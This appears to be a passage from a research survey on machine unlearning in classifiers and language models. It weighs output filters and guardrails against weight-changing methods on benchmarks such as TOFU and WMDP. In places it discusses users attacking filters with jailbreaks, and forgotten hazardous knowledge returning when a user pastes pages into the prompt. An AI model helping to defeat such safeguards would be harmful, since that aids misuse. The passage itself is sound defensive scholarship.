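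Normalisation changed none of the predicted labels, as expected from the algebra, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 69.2%. Setting z to zero or to random numbers changed about a fifth of the labels and gave no protection. Normalisation therefore reduced the attackers' success only by changing the part of the logits that the softmax discards. An attacker who saw only probabilities would do equally well against both filters.

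The last row of the table shows why we shouldn't judge a method by how much it retrains. Training a new last layer on the old features changes the weights through ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 and the face data this method was far easier to detect than either filter.

Even the normalised filter did not achieve weak unlearning. Baumhauer and colleagues also measured the gap between the two distributions of logits along 1,000 random directions. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was 0.115 for the naive filter and 0.038 for the normalised one, compared with 0.015 between two batches of retrained models. They call their method a heuristic and say that it does not strictly meet their own definition.

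### Automobiles that should look like trucks

Since both filters give the same probabilities, it matters whether those probabilities are right. They are the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class f struck out and the rest scaled up to add to one:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(f | x))

In the example, the original model assigns probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002 to an average member of the first class. Removing the first probability and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.88 and 0.12.

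In *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025) used the same formula as a training target. They fine-tuned a classifier until its outputs on the forgotten class matched q. In one variant, they kept all the original weights fixed and trained only two small added layers, one in the middle of the network and one at the end.

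They compared outputs with a retrained model's by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On images of the forgotten class, the variant with the original weights intact had an average distance of 0.043. Fine-tuning two of the original layers towards q reduced this to 0.023. Three other methods that change the original weights did worse than the intact variant: gradient ascent (0.048), ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set (0.062) and SalUn (0.049), which adjusts the weights most relevant to the forget set. By the weak standard, a model that keeps all its original weights can therefore be closer to a retrained model than one whose weights have changed.

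Matching probabilities is still harder than it looks, because a retrained model's mistakes follow a pattern. A classifier trained without images of automobiles usually labels them as trucks. Most evaluations check only that the unlearned model no longer outputs "automobile", not whether it outputs "truck" instead.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, the revised paper by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), turns this into a test. The tester trains a small classifier to recognise trucks from only the model's logit for "truck", then applies it to pictures of automobiles. With a retrained model, the classifier accepts about 90% of the automobiles as trucks. An unlearned model should score about the same, and a lower score suggests that it had once learned automobiles as a separate class. On CIFAR-10, the score was 77% after ordinary fine-tuning, 17% after gradient ascent and 7% after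 SalUn.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that the simple formula for q doesn't lean far enough towards similar classes. They correct it with a tilt,

q*(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp(β s_y)

where s_y is the similarity between class y and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength. If the second class in the example has a similarity of 1, the third a similarity of 0, and β is 1, then 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.95 and 0.05. A model fine-tuned towards the tilted probabilities scored 84% on the truck test, the closest of the eleven methods to retraining.

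This finding seems to conflict with the earlier one by Baumhauer and colleagues, who plotted the average probabilities for airplanes after normalisation and found that they matched those of retrained models well. They used a much smaller network and a different class, so both results may be right, and how well plain rescaling works probably depends on the case. Either way, the criticism doesn't rule out filters, because a tilt only adds a term to each logit, and a linear filter can include that. In the example, the developer would choose z = (3, 0) instead of (2, 0).

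### Filters for generative models

In *FAST*, Panda and AP (2023) make the most direct case for filters, arguing that filtering is a form of weak unlearning when the developer can't access the model's weights or training data. Their models generate images from lists of random numbers. A user marks some images as unwanted, such as faces with a fringe, and some as acceptable. The method finds the direction in the space of those lists that separates the two groups, and discards any new image whose list lies too far along it.

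Their definition carries the (ε, δ) inequalities of the previous section over from weights to outputs. They then compare three image generators (one retrained, one weakly unlearned and one filtered) with an ideal generator that produces only acceptable images, in the right proportions. If the retrained generator is within ε₁ of the ideal and the filtered one within ε₂, then for any set O of acceptable images

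|ln Pr[filtered ∈ O] − ln Pr[unlearned ∈ O]| ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂

The proof only adds up the distances between neighbouring distributions. The difficulty is the assumption about ε₂, that the filter is already close to the ideal. Distance here is the largest difference in log-probability over all sets of images. The ideal probability of unwanted images is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity, so ε₂ is infinite if a filter lets through even one unwanted image in a thousand. The theorem therefore covers only filters that never let one through.

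Real filters are not that good. With 20 unwanted and 20 acceptable examples, Panda and AP's best variants reached an AUC of 0.83 for the digit 5 and 0.93 for fringes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These filters are useful, but the theorem doesn't show that they achieve weak unlearning.

Still, the idea behind it is sound in simpler cases. Suppose a generator produces each of the ten digits 10% of the time. If a perfect filter discards the fives and draws again, each remaining digit appears 11.1% of the time, roughly as expected after retraining without fives. This match depends on the filter drawing again rather than showing an error message.

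In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block and Shakkottai (2026) apply a similar method to large generative models and call it unlearning. They freeze the model, flatten its sharpest probability peaks, and then reweight its outputs with a small classifier trained to distinguish retain-set examples from forget-set examples. They found that reweighting without flattening can fail when the forget set is narrow and concentrated. Like linear filtration, the method aims to adjust the output distribution rather than to refuse.

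### A filter can become part of the weights

A common way to tell unlearning from filtering is to ask whether the weights changed. Linear filtration shows why this doesn't work. The filter multiplies the logits by F, and the last layer has just multiplied the features by W, so the developer can do both at once:

F (W f(x)) = (F W) f(x)

The product F W is an ordinary last layer with one row fewer than before. The developer installs it and deletes W. Baumhauer and colleagues consider this important because the developer may no longer be allowed to keep the original classifier.

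The multiplication turns an unchanged model with an output filter into a changed model without one. Both systems give the same answer to every possible input, and their networks compute the same values before the last layer. Anyone who says that the first system merely hides the class while the second has unlearned it needs a reason other than the difference in weights.

One practical difference is that someone who copies the first system's weights gets the original classifier, while someone who copies the second system's weights doesn't. How much protection this gives depends on what remains in the earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues deliberately built a similar case by setting the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity and training only the last layer to reproduce the result, which took 6.2 seconds. On a standard membership test, their method came closest of six to matching a retrained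 model, and on a measure of output similarity it came second closest, even though it left all the earlier layers unchanged. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise finds that a model can succeed on output measures while its internal representations differ from a retrained model's.

Most filters can't be merged into a layer this way. For example, a program that searches finished text for a phone number is not a matrix, so it can't be multiplied into the layer's weights.

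### A filter that refuses usually fails

The weak definition admits filters in principle, but it excludes the most common kind. Suppose someone asks a question about the forget set, and the retrained model would decline to answer 1% of the time. The filtered system always declines, in the same words. If R is the set of refusals, one of the two (ε, δ) inequalities, applied to outputs, becomes

1 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ

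With δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. An ε that large allows one probability to be a hundred times the other, so the two need not be similar.

The other inequality is worse for the filter. The retrained model gives a real answer 99% of the time and the filtered system never does, so

0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

No value of ε can satisfy this when δ is 0. The developer would have to set δ to at least 0.99, and then the definition requires almost nothing. If the filter let one answer in a thousand through, a finite ε could work with δ at 0, but it would have to be at least ln 990, about 6.9.

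The calculation depends on how often the retrained model refuses. If its other training had taught it to decline 99% of questions about private individuals' phone numbers, a filter that always declined in the same words would satisfy both inequalities with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. More often the retrained model will answer, sometimes correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it may classify some forget-set examples correctly because it generalises from the retain set, in which case the unlearned model should too. A filter that blocks those answers makes the outputs less like the retrained model's.

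A developer could hide the failure by averaging over all questions. If one question in a million concerns Susan, refusing every such question changes the overall distribution of outputs by at most one part in a million, which even a tiny δ allows. Anyone who applies the approximate definition to a chatbot therefore has to apply it to the questions about Susan separately.

To pass such a test, a filter must give the answer the retrained model would have given. For a classifier with nine remaining labels, the original model's second choice is a reasonable guess at that answer. If a language model is asked for Susan's number, the retrained model might decline, say that it doesn't know, or invent a number, and the filter would have to do each of these about as often as the retrained model would.

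## The view that a filter is enough when users see only outputs

A third standard, non-disclosure, doesn't involve comparison with a retrained model. On this view, a system has forgotten something for practical purposes when it doesn't reveal it to its users. For example, if Susan wants to stop strangers getting her phone number from a chatbot, it is enough that the chatbot declines every time, even if a retrained model would behave differently. An output filter can achieve this without any change to the weights.

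### The case for guardrails

Most people who use a large model reach it through a company's website or API, so they have no access to the weights and can learn about the model only from its answers. Thaker and colleagues point out that most research on unlearning in language models also measured success by the model's outputs. If a developer claims that a fine-tuned model has forgotten Harry Potter because it no longer answers questions about him, a developer with a filter can make the same claim on the same evidence. Thaker and colleagues compared guardrails with fine-tuning on three tests of unlearning and concluded in 2024 that the results could be comparable.

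In 2024 there was little evidence that fine-tuning was harder to get around than filtering, even though it changes the model's weights. Thaker and colleagues admit that an added prompt may be especially open to jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a restriction), because the data still influences the weights. But they note that other researchers had extracted Harry Potter material from a model fine-tuned to forget the books. They also acknowledge that neither their guardrails nor earlier fine-tuning work on Harry Potter and on TOFU meets a formal definition of unlearning.

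Guardrails also had some advantages over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires a set of examples and further training, while a prompt takes minutes to add. Thaker and colleagues did need some trial and error to find good prompts. In their experiments, fine-tuned models were also more likely to make something up about the forgotten topic, while guardrails more reliably produced a refusal.

The argument depends on how users behave. Thaker and colleagues assume "honest but curious" users, who may ask anything about the forgotten material but don't try to defeat the guardrail. *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking* reports that input filters leak far more when users attack them.

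Thaker and colleagues do not present guardrails as a universal solution. They suggest, for example, that a prompt could hide revoked data until the developer can fine-tune the model.

### Harry Potter and the invented authors

In the first of the three tests, the model has to complete sentences about the world of the Harry Potter books. One describes a phoenix in Dumbledore's tower and stops just before revealing what its tears are known for. A model that has forgotten the books should be unable to finish it.

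The guardrail was an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books. GPT-4 did well by declining to answer. Llama-2-7b was less reliable. When given a sentence about a potion that lets the drinker look like someone else, it replied that it had never heard of such a thing, and then named Polyjuice Potion.

The instruction also made the model much worse at other tasks. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. The instruction goes in front of every question, even those unrelated to Harry Potter. A developer could add it only to relevant questions, but would then need a filter to find them.

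TOFU, the second test, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model contains no information about them until a researcher fine-tunes it on their biographies. The researcher can therefore get a retrained model by fine-tuning another copy on all but 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. This takes little compute, whereas retraining a model without facts scattered through its original training data cannot be done so easily.

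Most of the filters did very well on TOFU, while with the fine-tuning methods published alongside it, it was hard to make a model forget some authors and still answer questions about the rest.

But TOFU is unusually easy to filter. Its questions nearly always name the author, whereas a question about a real person might mention only a job and a street. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it had generated the biographies. Thaker and colleagues give the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records. GPT-4 would have no information about those patients, and sending their details to an outside company for checking would be a privacy risk. The trained classifier avoids this privacy risk because the hospital can run it on its own computers.

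### Questions about weapons

The third test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. A model should do badly on them, where guessing among four options gets 25%, and still do well on MMLU, a general exam that includes related subjects such as virology.

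An output filter can't tell whether a multiple-choice answer such as "B" is dangerous, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions. They used Llama-2-7b to check whether a question concerned topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If not, the system prompted the base model to give a random incorrect answer. They also trained a classifier on half the questions from WMDP and the related MMLU subjects and tested it on the other half.

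The main competitor was RMU, a fine-tuning method published together with WMDP. Yoon and colleagues group it with methods that make a model's answers on the target material unreliable by distorting its internal activations on that material. The table shows accuracy in percent, where lower is better in the three WMDP columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | All of MMLU |
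|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Added prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

RMU did much better than the simple filter on dangerous biology and cybersecurity, but it had no effect on chemistry. It also cut accuracy in ordinary virology to the level of guessing, while the filter left that accuracy almost unchanged.

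The trained classifier nearly matched RMU on biology, but the comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on questions from the test itself, while RMU was trained on scientific text from the web. When Thaker and colleagues trained their classifier on WMDP's own collection of articles, it did no better than chance at sorting the test questions. The simple filter also had an advantage, because WMDP questions are more advanced than those in MMLU. It was separating questions by difficulty, so it would also block a hard but harmless question.

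### Corrupting the question

These guardrails either returned a refusal or instructed the model to act ignorant. Later researchers tried to make an unchanged model answer as though it really didn't know, and called this unlearning.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a classifier to detect whether a question falls within the topic to be forgotten. If it does, the system corrupts the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, by adding noise to the first number in each list before the model processes them. In an example from their conference slides, the question is who teaches Defense Against the Dark Arts in Harry's first year. The model normally answers Professor Quirrell, but with the corrupted embeddings it apologises that it cannot provide "the personal information of Harry's first year".

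The strength of the noise, σ, is set in advance. Let d(σ) be the average gap between the system's scores on some chosen measures and the scores that a retrained model would probably get. The developer measures the gap a little above and a little below the current σ, then moves in the direction that makes it smaller:

σₖ₊₁ = σₖ − η · [d(σₖ + μ) − d(σₖ − μ)] / (2μ)

μ is the distance from the current σ to each trial value, and η controls the size of the move. Suppose the target is 25% accuracy, the current σ is 5, and μ is 1. If the model scores 40% at σ = 4 and 30% at σ = 6, the gaps from the target are 0.15 and 0.05, and the fraction is −0.05. With η = 20, the next σ is 6. The developer needs only the model's outputs to calculate this, not its gradients.

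On WMDP biology, the method reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64.2% to 24.7%, and its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. Liu and colleagues used the same noise setting on 100 models. The accuracy of the largest, with 236 billion parameters, fell from 76.5% to 23.2%, again with no loss on MMLU. The method was also more selective than RMU. When the task was to forget law but keep jurisprudence, Zephyr's accuracy in jurisprudence stayed at 74.1%, while RMU reduced it to 37.0%.

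Liu and colleagues explicitly aim at weak unlearning. They note that a good classifier with a fixed refusal would already address the risk of disclosure, but a retrained model would hardly ever give that refusal. Their own criterion is looser than the definition because it requires only similar average scores. Two systems that guess at random will both score about 25% but disagree on most questions. A retrained model might also score above 25%, since someone who has studied only ordinary biology can often rule out a wrong option.

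The slides list two limitations. The method does not work for models whose weights are public, and it relies on a strong classifier. If the classifier misses a question, the original model answers it in full.

### Blocking the answer as the model writes it

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, intervene while the model is writing. Suppose someone asks for Susan's number. A small classifier flags the question, and the system looks up the most similar answer in the forget set and extracts the phrases to forbid, in this case "555-123-4567". The model then writes its reply by beam search, which means that it keeps several partial replies and extends the ones with the lowest cost. Each new token adds

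cost = −log P(token) + penalty

The penalty is infinite if the new token starts to match a forbidden phrase, or if the latest word is too close in meaning to one. Suppose the model gives the first token of Susan's number a probability of 0.9 and some other token 0.02. The token from Susan's number gets an infinite score, while the other gets 3.9 (the negative log of 0.02) plus perhaps a small penalty. The lower score wins, so the reply continues with the other token, and the user gets a fluent answer without the forbidden phrase.

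Deng and colleagues used Llama-2-7b to compare GUARD with a plain output filter on the questions about two forgotten TOFU authors. Overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the replies match the wording of the true answers. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference from the retrained model, so a higher value means less evidence of a difference.

| System | Overlap with true answers | Forget quality |
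|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.985 | 0.000004 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.482 | 0.007 |
| Output filter | 0 | 0.0002 |
| GUARD | 0.391 | 0.165 |
| Retrained model | 0.408 | 1 |

The output filter never discloses the information it is meant to withhold, which makes it unlike the retrained model. GUARD comes much closer to retraining than gradient ascent does, even though only gradient ascent changes the weights. However, the test has only 40 questions, all about two authors, so it can easily miss a real difference.

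The resemblance also disappeared on MUSE-News, which tests whether models have unlearned a set of BBC articles. On questions about the articles, the retrained model scored 33.1, the output filter 0.3 and GUARD 4.9. Deng and colleagues count GUARD's result as a success because the benchmark treats lower scores as better. Under weak unlearning it would be a failure, because GUARD scored far lower than a model that was never trained on the articles.

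GUARD also requires the developer to keep the data that someone like Susan asked it to forget, because the method finds the forbidden phrases by looking up the original answers.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) works on the finished draft and so comes closest to an ordinary output filter. Thaker and colleagues had warned that guardrails may become slower and less accurate as the list of things to forget grows. To address this, the system searches the list for the few entries most similar to the question and draft, and checks the draft against only those. If it finds a leak, it rewrites the draft without the overlapping information. A small set of extra weights does the checking and rewriting, and the original weights don't change.

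Steering a model's activations is another way to avoid retraining. On TOFU's smallest forget set, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* came closer to the retrained model's output distribution than any of 16 other methods, including some that change the weights.

### Reasoning about what to withhold

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, return to prompting but write a new prompt for each question. The first step is to decide whether the question concerns something forgotten. For private data, the detector adds up three numbers:

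f(x) = name match + highest similarity + classifier vote

The name match is 1 if the question names someone on the list and 0 otherwise. The second number measures how similar the question is to the closest stored paraphrase of a forbidden question. The last is 1 if a trained classifier labels the question private. If the total exceeds a threshold, a second language model writes step-by-step instructions for handling the question, which the system gives to the base model along with a relevant policy. DRAGON stores no answers, so someone who stole its database would not find Susan's number, although her name would still have to be on the list.

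On WMDP biology, DRAGON reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73.1% to 26.2%, with MMLU unchanged at 68.0%. RMU reduced the same model's biology accuracy only to 66.8%. Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed refusals are unhelpful because they ignore what the user asked. In their tests, the similarity in meaning between question and reply was 0.08 for a fixed refusal and 0.51 for DRAGON.

For TOFU, DRAGON invents details about the author and prompts the model to use them. The true record lists one author's father as a florist and his mother as a game developer, but with DRAGON the model calls them a writer and a police officer. This hides the truth, though with a real person it could spread false information about them.

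The TOFU results show how easily the aim can shift from matching a retrained model to preventing correct answers. Wang and colleagues use a deviation score that rises when a system reproduces forgotten answers or fails to reproduce the others. With two forgotten authors, the original model scores 94.1, the retrained model 41.1 and DRAGON 21.4. Lower is better, so DRAGON outperforms the model it is supposed to resemble. A simpler system, which filters questions and adds a prompt, scores 43.5, much closer to the retrained model. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as a model that looks as if it never trained on the forget set, which they take to mean that it should not answer correctly. These are different goals, because a model that never trained on the forget set will sometimes answer correctly.

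### Is it enough not to answer?

Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient if the developer only needs to control outputs, but they argue that it is a different goal from unlearning. A test with a fixed set of questions measures how well the system controls its answers to those questions, and another wording may still bring the information out. Refusals also don't remove derived capabilities, such as the mathematical skill a model gained from another company's solutions.

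The first point is a problem even for people who care only about disclosure. It is reasonable to assume that most people who might ask about Susan are honest but curious. That assumption is much less reasonable for WMDP, where the main concern is a user who is trying to build a weapon and has a strong reason to attack the filter. A filter that prevents disclosure only to cooperative users is therefore least adequate for the information that would do the most harm if disclosed.

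The second point depends on why someone wants the system to forget. Refusals don't satisfy the company that wants its competitor to lose that skill. But Susan may not mind the tiny effect her record has on the model's other answers, since she only wanted to keep strangers from getting her number.

Removing information from a model would defeat the purpose when some users still need it. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, consider an organisation whose model should give confidential information to employees and trusted partners but withhold it from everyone else. They describe their model as one that pretends to forget. Retraining without the confidential documents would keep the information from outsiders, but also from employees.

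## The view that removal and suppression are two goals with two names

Susan might ask a developer to forget her phone number for two reasons. She may object that the developer trained on her data without her consent. A filter doesn't resolve that objection, because the model is still partly a product of her data. Or she may want strangers to stop getting her number from the chatbot, in which case retraining without her data may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues therefore call removal and suppression "two very different goals". They argue that neither can replace the other, and that people who treat them as interchangeable misjudge what unlearning can achieve.

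One reason is that a model's outputs often draw on what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, meaning patterns the model picks up across many examples. A developer can delete a picture of Spiderman from the training data, but can't delete the idea of Spiderman in the same way because it isn't a record.

Suppression in this sense covers much more than filters. It includes fine-tuning a model away from some content without any guarantee about what stays in the weights, and most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at some form of suppression. Bogen and colleagues remark that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and bear "more resemblance to alignment", the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A developer who trains a model to decline questions about Susan uses much the same techniques as one who trains it to decline questions about bombs.

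This remark is a reason not to call a filter unlearning, but it applies equally to most fine-tuning. Only retraining, and methods proven to produce a result that resembles retraining, qualify as removal. Someone who accepts the argument can't reject filtering as unlearning and still accept gradient ascent merely because it changes the weights.

### The five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Suppressing an output may leave the information in the weights, where it can still surface or affect other answers. Conversely, removing data doesn't reliably suppress the output.

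The other three apply to both goals. A model differs from its outputs, although most researchers judge unlearning by prompting the model. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps the records of similar patients. A user then gives the patient's age and address and asks about her health, and the model infers the right answer from the similar patients. An output also differs from the use someone makes of it. A harmless answer about chemistry can become part of a harmful plan, and no unlearning method can anticipate every such plan. Lastly, removal and suppression both tend to affect information nobody meant to change.

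Most objections to filters concern information that stays in the weights. Less attention goes to the opposite problem, where a model still produces content after the developer has removed the data.

### Removing the data may not stop the output

A model retrained without Susan's phone number may still produce it by chance, but the risk is small. If the model has learned that numbers in her neighbourhood begin with 555-123, a random guess at the last four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The user would also have no way of knowing that the guess was right.

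Ordinary text can be much easier to reconstruct. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model and collected passages it could complete word for word. They then deleted every training sequence that shared a run of n tokens with one of these passages and retrained the model. The retrained model still completed some of the passages exactly, though less often when n was smaller, which makes the deletion stricter. The share of passages still completed stayed fairly stable across model sizes.

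The researchers give two explanations. In some cases, shorter fragments of the passage had survived. If n is 10, the deletion removes a document that shares ten tokens in a row with the passage but leaves one that shares only nine. Other passages were so predictable, as a list of the months would be, that the model could produce them without having seen them.

A developer could respond by deleting more, but somebody has to decide how much. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with images of Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything that might help a model draw him also removes comic books, spiders, the human figure, and the colours red and blue.

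### Mickey Mouse from licensed photographs

The CommonCanvas image generators come close to a real test. Their developers trained them only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on certain terms. According to the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), there were roughly 70 million of these images, and human judges found the largest model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger collection from the web.

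Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a stand-in for a model retrained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. When they gave it the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it produced a picture that resembled him. The only training images of him were personal photographs, such as those from Disney World. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by one of the CommonCanvas models. Two of the prompts were "Spider Man" and "Spider Man solo".

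Both papers reproduce training photographs in which the characters appear, so the model learned from images of them, though not from the studios' own. The pictures therefore don't show that a model can draw a character that was absent from its training data. The captions may also have helped. Most Creative Commons images lack suitable captions, so the developers had another model write them, and a captioning model that could already recognize Spider-Man could have put his name on a photograph of someone in costume. The pictures are also selected examples, with different random seeds and settings, so they show that the model can draw the characters but not how often it does.

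Even so, the developer here had trained the model without the owner's pictures, as a copyright owner might ask, and the model still produced the character. An output filter that recognised Mickey Mouse could have stopped the picture, which removing the owner's works did not do.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also recover a removed fact by reasoning. For example, a developer might remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. If the model still retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can infer that they are siblings.

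*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter goal for such cases. A method achieves deep unlearning of a fact if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model still knows afterwards, using a given set of rules such as "two people with the same father are siblings". If the method removes the fact but it can still be deduced, the unlearning is superficial.

Deep unlearning can also remove too much. In one example, the model keeps only the fact that Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband, from which the target fact can't be deduced. It could also have safely kept the fact that she is his wife, since that adds no new information. The paper therefore defines a minimal form of deep unlearning.

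But a model's knowledge is rarely all or nothing. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounts for how confident the model is in each fact and tests whether a strong language model, acting as an adversary, can infer the target from related facts. It finds that evaluations that ignore the connections between facts often greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured what deep unlearning costs. They took 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, choosing those that the model could infer in the most ways. Each way is a path of supporting facts. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so they define its confidence C(P) as the model's lowest confidence in any fact on the path P. The score for a path is

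s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) / C_before(P)

or simply 1 if the model now gets any fact on the path wrong. For example, if the model was 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that he is Ginny's, the path has a confidence of 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second figure to 40%, the score is 0.5.

They compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they could find, and the targets with a "minimum cut". A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, where a fact has more weight if the model is more confident in it. In the Weasley example, forgetting who Ginny's father is would be enough. The table gives results for a more stable variant of gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on facts to retain. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered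 the same way as before.

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: path score | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: path score | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning everything that supported the targets almost completely broke the paths in Gemma, but it also changed four in five nearby answers. The minimum cut was a much better compromise for Qwen than for Gemma. The minimum cut also became less effective as the list of targets grew. In Qwen, the average path score over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

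A high score can also come from a badly damaged model. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent on Gemma to remove all the supporting facts, the path score was a perfect 1. But every nearby answer changed, and the model scored zero on a reasoning test, though its result on a general exam barely fell. The path score also measures only how far the supporting facts have weakened, not whether the model would still answer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

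Deep unlearning requires more than matching a retrained model. If the forget set contains only the sentence that names Ron and Ginny as siblings, a retrained model still learns who their father is and may infer that they are siblings. A filter that blocks the sentence removes nothing from K, so it can't achieve deep unlearning either. A user could get around the filter by asking who each character's father is. The developer could block those answers too, but this would also block people who ask about Arthur Weasley for other reasons, the same sort of loss as in the table.

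### Knowledge handed back in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for forgotten knowledge to return. Language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any text about a certain explosive, and a user then pastes in a few pages about it and asks for help with the procedure. The model can then act as though it had never forgotten, because the prompt provides the missing facts and the model still knows general chemistry.

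Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning can't keep a model from giving impermissible help, and that developers will need content filters in addition to unlearning. This supports using separate names for the two, and it means that developers can't treat filters as a temporary substitute until better unlearning methods arrive.

How much this matters depends on who already has the information. Someone who pastes Susan's number into a chatbot learns nothing by getting it back. But if the chatbot can search the web, it may find her number on a page and add that page to its prompt, and then the user does learn something new. In the explosives case, the user already has some of the information and wants the model's help to apply it, so the argument is strongest for dangerous skills.

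### Where a filter falls in the competing vocabularies

Psychologists drew a similar distinction in the 1960s. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people study a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once, with one, two or four words in each named category. People who received the category names as cues during recall remembered more words than people who did not, especially from long lists with few words per category. Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that many of the words people failed to recall without cues were still intact in memory. In their terms, as Koriat (2000) puts it, more information is available in memory than is accessible at any moment. A model that reveals a "forgotten" fact only in response to an unusual prompt fits this description well. A filtered system fits it less well and is closer to a person who remembers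 a word but doesn't say it, because the model retrieves the fact easily and a separate component withholds it.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. Their table doesn't list plain output filters, but it puts the nearest methods, which adjust logits or block tokens that match a forgotten answer, under suppression. They still count these methods as unlearning. They define the task as bringing the output distribution close to the retrained model's, and explicitly allow methods that don't change the weights.

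The weakness of this scheme is that a method may not do what its designer intended. Ren and colleagues themselves discuss findings that many methods intended for removal behave more like suppression. Their table lists gradient ascent as removal because of its aim, but by Bogen and colleagues' criteria it would be suppression unless someone could prove that the resulting model resembles a retrained one.

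Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, classify results rather than intentions, and use three levels:

- Behavioural suppression: the model no longer produces the content in response to ordinary prompts. This stops casual users.
- Representation-level attenuation: the model's internal traces of the content are weaker, though an attacker may still recover part of it. This makes an attack harder for someone who also knows, for example, the model's architecture.
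- True forgetting: the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues consider only this level robust against an attacker who has the weights.

A filter counts as behavioural suppression, but only if the definition covers whole systems, because the model behind the filter still produces the content. Shankar and colleagues accept behavioural suppression as a sufficient defence against users who try to extract copyrighted text. They ask for attenuation to protect personal information, and for true forgetting to deal with hazardous knowledge and backdoors. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting.

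They define true forgetting as equivalence to a retrained model, but they also describe it as a state in which the knowledge no longer exists in the weights. The first implies the second only if the model can't learn or deduce the same knowledge from the retain set. A model retrained without one collection of virology papers may pick up the same facts from textbooks. So even true forgetting, as they define it, might not provide the protection they want against hazardous knowledge.

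The distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw between untraining and unlearning concerns how much the developer wants to take out: only the effect of the examples in F, or the whole concept or behaviour that they represent. Let F_full be all the training examples of that concept. Unlearning, in their sense, then requires

U(A(D), F, D) ≈ A(D \ F_full)

Here ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable by some chosen measure.

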